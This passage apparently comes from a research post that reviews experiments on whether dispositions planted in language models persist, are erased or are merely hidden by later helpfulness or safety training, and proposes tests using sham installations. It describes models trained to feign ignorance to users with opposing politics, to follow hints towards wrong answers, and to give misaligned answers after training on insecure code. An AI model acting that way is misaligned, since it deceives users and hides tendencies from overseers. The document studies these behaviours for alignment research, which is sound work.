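5. Weaken the helpfulness training, for instance by subtracting a helpfulness vector, and measure the gap once more.

The table gives invented accuracy gaps, in percentage points, before and after the last step.

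| What happened | Installed, then helpfulness data | Installed, then neutral data | Sham, then helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness outweighed the disposition | 1, then 9 | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| Helpfulness training erased it | 1, then 1 | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 |
| Any further training would have erased it | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| The weakening itself created a gap | 1, then 9 | 10, then 18 | 0, then 8 |

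The first and last rows are identical for the installed copy with helpfulness training. They differ for the other two copies, whose gaps grow only if the weakening itself creates a gap.

Subtracting a vector could fail for technical reasons, so researchers need a second test of erasure. After helpfulness training, they can fine-tune both the installed copy and the sham on a few new examples of carelessness towards charity B. If, for example, the installed copy reaches a gap of five points after 20 examples while the sham needs 100, some trace of the installed disposition must have survived. If both need 100, erasure is more likely.

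A faster return of the carelessness doesn't prove that it had been outweighed, because the model might have kept only part of what it had learned, such as a habit of distinguishing the two names, and lost any inclination to be careless. The evidence is stronger if the carelessness comes back without any new examples of it.

### Installing a preference that generalises

The first two steps are harder than they sound. One group of researchers tried to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, to withhold help from users whose taste in fruit conflicted with its own. A hidden instruction gave the model a favourite fruit and described the user. The training data contained 6,000 correct answers to general knowledge questions from users who shared the model's taste or whose taste was unknown, and 6,000 refusals or evasive answers to users who disagreed.

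The researchers then used politics instead of fruit. A model described as a strong supporter of the Democratic Party told a Republican user that it didn't know which of four numbers was the smallest prime ending in 5. But the model did not become evasive when the prompt mentioned things associated with Republicans without naming the party. The researchers judged this by reading examples and did not measure it systematically.

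They also trained the model to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and contradict those who didn't. It learned to do this on examples like those in its training data. But when they tested it with film genres and philosophy questions, its answers didn't differ significantly from the original model's. In another version, three-quarters of the training examples contradicted the user, and the model agreed less often with both groups. Its agreement rate fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste and from 72.0% to 67.0% with the others.

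In these experiments, the model got its preference from the prompt and learned in training only a rule about what to do with it. A preference that the model carries in its parameters might generalise better or worse. A disposition that appears only on questions resembling the training data is a poor stand-in for a general leaning towards charity A. If it vanished after helpfulness training, a small change in how the model processes the prompt might explain this.

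### Safety habits under helpfulness training

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) installed cautious behaviour in four open models and then trained them to be helpful. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 (14B). He tested them with ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools.

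Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user says that a patient needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say how large. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 milligrams twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it prompted the user to confirm the new dose.

All four models scored poorly on safety from the start, so Plaut had to install caution in them first. He had expected them to be cautious already and helpfulness training to make them reckless. He collected 3,888 attempts at the tasks from 27 models (some were compressed versions of the same model), and two of these models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. He made DPO pairs from attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2.

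He trained models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, and on both in either order, with β set to 0.05 or 0.1. Each run used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. He never scored a trained model with the evaluator that had supplied its training labels. He repeated everything with three random seeds.

To measure how much of the caution survived, Plaut defines safety persistence as

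$$\mathrm{Persist}(S,\beta)=\frac{\mathrm{Safety}(S,H)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}{\mathrm{Safety}(S)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ is the model trained only on safety, $H$ is trained only on helpfulness, and $S,H$ is trained on safety and then on helpfulness, all with the same β. The result is 1 if the later helpfulness training made no difference to safety, and 0 if it left the model no safer than $H$.

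With a β of 0.05, Phi 4's safety score, averaged over the two evaluators, is 2.66 after safety training, 1.55 after helpfulness training and 2.39 after both. Its safety persistence is therefore (2.39 − 1.55) / (2.66 − 1.55), or 0.76. Persistence averaged 0.84 across the four models at both values of β, with individual results between 0.64 and 1.05. Training a larger number of added parameters gave averages of 0.80 and 0.92.

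Much less persisted in the other direction. On average, 11% of the helpfulness difference survived later safety training at a β of 0.05, and 4% at a β of 0.1.

Plaut argues that the divergence penalty does not explain why the second round of training changed behaviour far less than the first. Both rounds penalised divergence from a reference model, which was the original model in the first round and the safety-trained model in the second.

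#### Whether the helpfulness training worked

Plaut acknowledges that safety may have persisted because his helpfulness training was ineffective. He is sceptical of this explanation but hasn't ruled it out, and his scores give it considerable support. The table shows his scores for a β of 0.05, averaged over the four models and both evaluators.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developers' own | 1.35 | 2.22 |
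| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Helpfulness training barely changed the average helpfulness score of the original models. Three improved slightly, while Llama's score fell from 2.26 to 1.95. The original models may have had little room to improve, but the safety-trained models had plenty, and their average rose only from 1.48 to 1.62.

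This also changes how to interpret the low figure for helpfulness persistence. Helpfulness training had produced hardly any gains that safety training could remove. The 0.73 difference between the models trained only on helpfulness and those trained only on safety arose almost entirely because safety training reduced helpfulness.

Plaut's experiment therefore shows that an installed habit can survive training on several thousand DPO pairs labelled for helpfulness. It doesn't show whether the habit would survive helpfulness training that works, which is what the outweighing argument is about.

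### Two preferences trained in sequence

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* gives clearer evidence that both rounds of training worked. It used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on one objective and then another, in both orders, with four datasets. It measured the share of new answer pairs in which training moved the model towards the better answer, compared with the original model. A share of 50% means no net movement.

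Each order provides a model trained only on the objective that comes second in the other order, so we can apply Plaut's formula to these results. The last column shows the values it gives.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | First objective after its own training | After both | After the second training alone | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 41.1% | 0.78 |
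| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 38.1% | 0.62 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 73.5% | 1.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 51.4% | 0.38 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 45.3% | 0.85 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 0.39 |

Harmlessness survived helpfulness training better than helpfulness survived harmlessness training, as in Plaut's experiment. But verbosity also survived better than coherence, so the effect may not be specific to safety. In every dataset in the table, the objective that moved further in the first round of training survived the second round better.

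On the fourth dataset, UltraFeedback, training on honesty alone improved instruction following slightly more than training on instruction following did (85.8% against 85.1%). This makes the formula's denominator close to zero, so the result is meaningless. A charity experiment would have the same problem if the installed gap were small.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* also looked for signs that the second round was undoing the first. At several points in the second round, it compared the direction training was pushing the parameters with the direction that would have improved the first objective. The two were almost at right angles in all eight runs, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028 (−1 would mean direct opposition).

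This fits the idea that later training adds to an earlier preference without removing it, but it is weak evidence. The researchers trained about 84 million parameters, and in that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Earlier preferences also weakened in several runs even though the directions weren't opposed, so a right angle doesn't guarantee that a preference is intact.

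### Compassion under helpfulness and coding data

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, found that helpfulness data did much more damage to an installed value than programming data did. They began with a Llama 3.1 8B model given extra training on 3,000 synthetic documents promoting compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general requests and replies from a dataset called Dolly, and another on 5,000 programming examples from a dataset called Magicoder. The settings were otherwise the same.

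They measured compassion with ANIMA, a benchmark of practical questions that affect animals. In one, a farmer is considering culling wild horses on his land. A language model judges, for example, whether the answer considers the animals' interests and mentions less harmful options. ANIMA also includes control questions to check that the model being tested does not extend moral concern to things that couldn't plausibly be sentient.

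| Later training | ANIMA score | Control questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 56% |
| Helpfulness data | 35.7% | 22% |
| Coding data | 65.2% | 78% |

The coding data controls for the effect of further training in general, and training on 5,000 examples of it did not significantly change the compassion score. But the model trained on helpfulness data also became much worse at the control questions, which compassion does not help answer. Two of the 20 answers that Seawell and colleagues checked for quality were partly incoherent. The researchers acknowledge that this model may have lost ability in general, and that Dolly contains errors and poorly written replies.

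They therefore repeated the comparison with GRPO and a different helpfulness dataset. The compassion score was again lower after helpfulness training (15.4%) than after training on code (30.3%). But the two runs used different reward models, so the data may not be the cause of the difference. Both scores are also far below the original 60.2%. Training on code halved the compassion score here, although it had left the score intact under supervised fine-tuning.

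Results on a broader test of moral reasoning are inconsistent. In one run with 67 English scenarios, the model trained on code outscored the one trained on helpfulness data by 25.5 percentage points. In a run that also included Hindi and Malay, its lead on the English scenarios was 2.8 points.

Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training may have suppressed compassion without destroying it, but they didn't test whether weakening the training would bring it back. They also didn't train a model that had never seen the compassion documents on the helpfulness data. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 35.7% comes from compassion that survived the helpfulness training.

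A related experiment suggests that the answer could be very little. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one model on documents about compassion and, as a sham installation, trained another in the same way on documents about urban density. On an earlier version of ANIMA, the compassion model scored 55.7% and the urban density model 44.8%. A model can therefore get a substantial score without any training in compassion.

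### Whether suppressed behaviour comes back

*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, comes closest to the return test. They installed a bad behaviour in a model, trained the model to stop, and then trained it further to see if the behaviour returned.

The first behaviour was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The prompt sometimes contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to follow it. They measured how often the model switched to the hinted answer on questions it could answer correctly without a hint. This training raised the rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

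They then suppressed the cheating in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning on correct reasoning, GRPO, and PEARL, their own variant of GRPO. PEARL also has the model continue answers that have already started to go wrong, and rewards it for recovering. Afterwards, they trained each resulting model on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples.

| Method of suppression | Cheating after suppression | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
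|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 3.8% |

The first two rates roughly doubled, although the new examples had nothing to do with cheating. The original model had followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time before any training to do so, so the increase may reflect a return of this ordinary suggestibility rather than a surviving installed habit. A sham model with the same suppression training would show how much of the increase depends on the installed cheating.

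The second behaviour was emergent misalignment, which the researchers induced by fine-tuning the model on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to eight open questions 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on 500 safety examples reduced this to 3.6%. When the researchers trained the model on insecure code again, the rate rose to 9.6% after 500 examples and 17.4% after 6,000.

Misalignment returned much more slowly when reinforcement learning had suppressed it. With GRPO, the rate stayed below 1% through 6,000 examples and reached 3.2% after 18,000. With PEARL, it stayed close to zero throughout. Both models were apparently harder to misalign with insecure code than the original model.

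If suppression can make a model more resistant to a behaviour than one that never had it, a slow return doesn't show that the behaviour was erased, because the new resistance could be hiding a tendency that is still there. The comparison model must therefore go through the same helpfulness training as the installed one, as the sham does in the procedure above, rather than be an untouched original.

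He and colleagues also trained directly against the cheating, and used safety data to counter the misalignment. Ordinary helpfulness training doesn't target a particular habit, so it might suppress a habit less thoroughly and also create less resistance.

### Why the results differ

An installed tendency mostly survived in Plaut's experiment but weakened considerably in the compassion experiment. The difference is probably partly because Plaut's helpfulness training had little effect on anything.

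The training data also opposed the tendencies to different degrees. In the attempts that Plaut used for training, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated, so his helpfulness pairs did little to reward less cautious answers. The log-odds formula predicts that caution will persist if the reward doesn't depend on it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, helpfulness training alone reduced the measure of harmlessness to 41.1%, below the neutral value of 50%, and harmlessness installed beforehand persisted less than in PKU-SafeRLHF.

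The training method also differs. Unlike DPO, supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate whole replies, including features unrelated to helpfulness. If the replies in Dolly rarely consider the interests of animals, the model learns to ignore those interests, even though nobody marked considering them as unhelpful. This agrees with the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning removed a political leaning more thoroughly than DPO, although the learning rates also differed.

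The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. GRPO sharply reduced compassion in an experiment by Seawell and colleagues. In another by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced it, but GRPO with a reward model for general helpfulness did not.

The outcomes also differ in sensitivity. Plaut's evaluators scored what an agent did with its tools, whereas ANIMA scores depend on what a model mentions. A model that began to write shorter answers could lose points on ANIMA without becoming more disposed to harm an animal.

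Carelessness towards charity B would probably be more vulnerable to helpfulness training than Plaut's safety habits were, because a careful answer is nearly always more useful than a careless one. But the training data wouldn't mention charity B, so it would discourage carelessness in general rather than the link with that charity specifically. The gap in log-odds between the charities could therefore remain even as the model became more accurate for both.

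### Whether installed traits resemble natural preferences

Installed dispositions may be a poor guide to natural ones. Experimenters usually install a disposition by training a model that is already an assistant on a few thousand very similar examples. A natural preference for a charity would be much weaker, and the model would pick it up from scattered remarks in an enormous amount of text, mostly before any assistant training. The model might store the two differently, so that helpfulness training erases one and only outweighs the other. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's experiment with helpful-assistant features, where the misalignment was also induced.

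The method of installation seems to matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to install compassion for animals in Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Compassion installed by documents | Compassion installed by questions and answers |
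|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large initial advantage had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples. The documents contained about 27 times as much text for the model to learn from, so that advantage may have come from quantity rather than format. The scores are also hard to interpret as measures of compassion alone, because unrelated training raised the second copy's score by more than 11 points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this increase is related to structural differences between their question-and-answer data and the instruction data.

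The order of training may matter too. Tice and colleagues installed beliefs about AI in base models and found that the effects survived later supervised fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note this finding and suggest that their own result may differ because they started from models that were already assistants. A natural preference formed in pretraining would be closer to the case Tice and colleagues studied.

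Researchers can therefore test the objection by installing carelessness towards charity B in several ways: with documents, with questions and answers, and with DPO pairs, each both before and after supervised fine-tuning. To keep the comparison fair, they should stop each installation once the accuracy gap reaches the same size, say ten points. If helpfulness training hides the gap in every version, and weakening that training brings the gap back, the result is more likely to extend to natural preferences. If the versions behave differently, the one installed in the base model with documents is probably the best guide to natural preferences, because it most resembles how they would arise.

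Researchers should also vary the size of the installed gap, because a large disposition could survive training that erases a small one. Testing smaller gaps would also show how small a gap the procedure can detect. Suppose weakening helpfulness training brings back installed gaps as small as two points, but produces no gap between two real charities that the model ranks far apart. Any natural disposition is then probably smaller than two points, unless training had erased it or the model stores it in a way that none of the installations reproduced.
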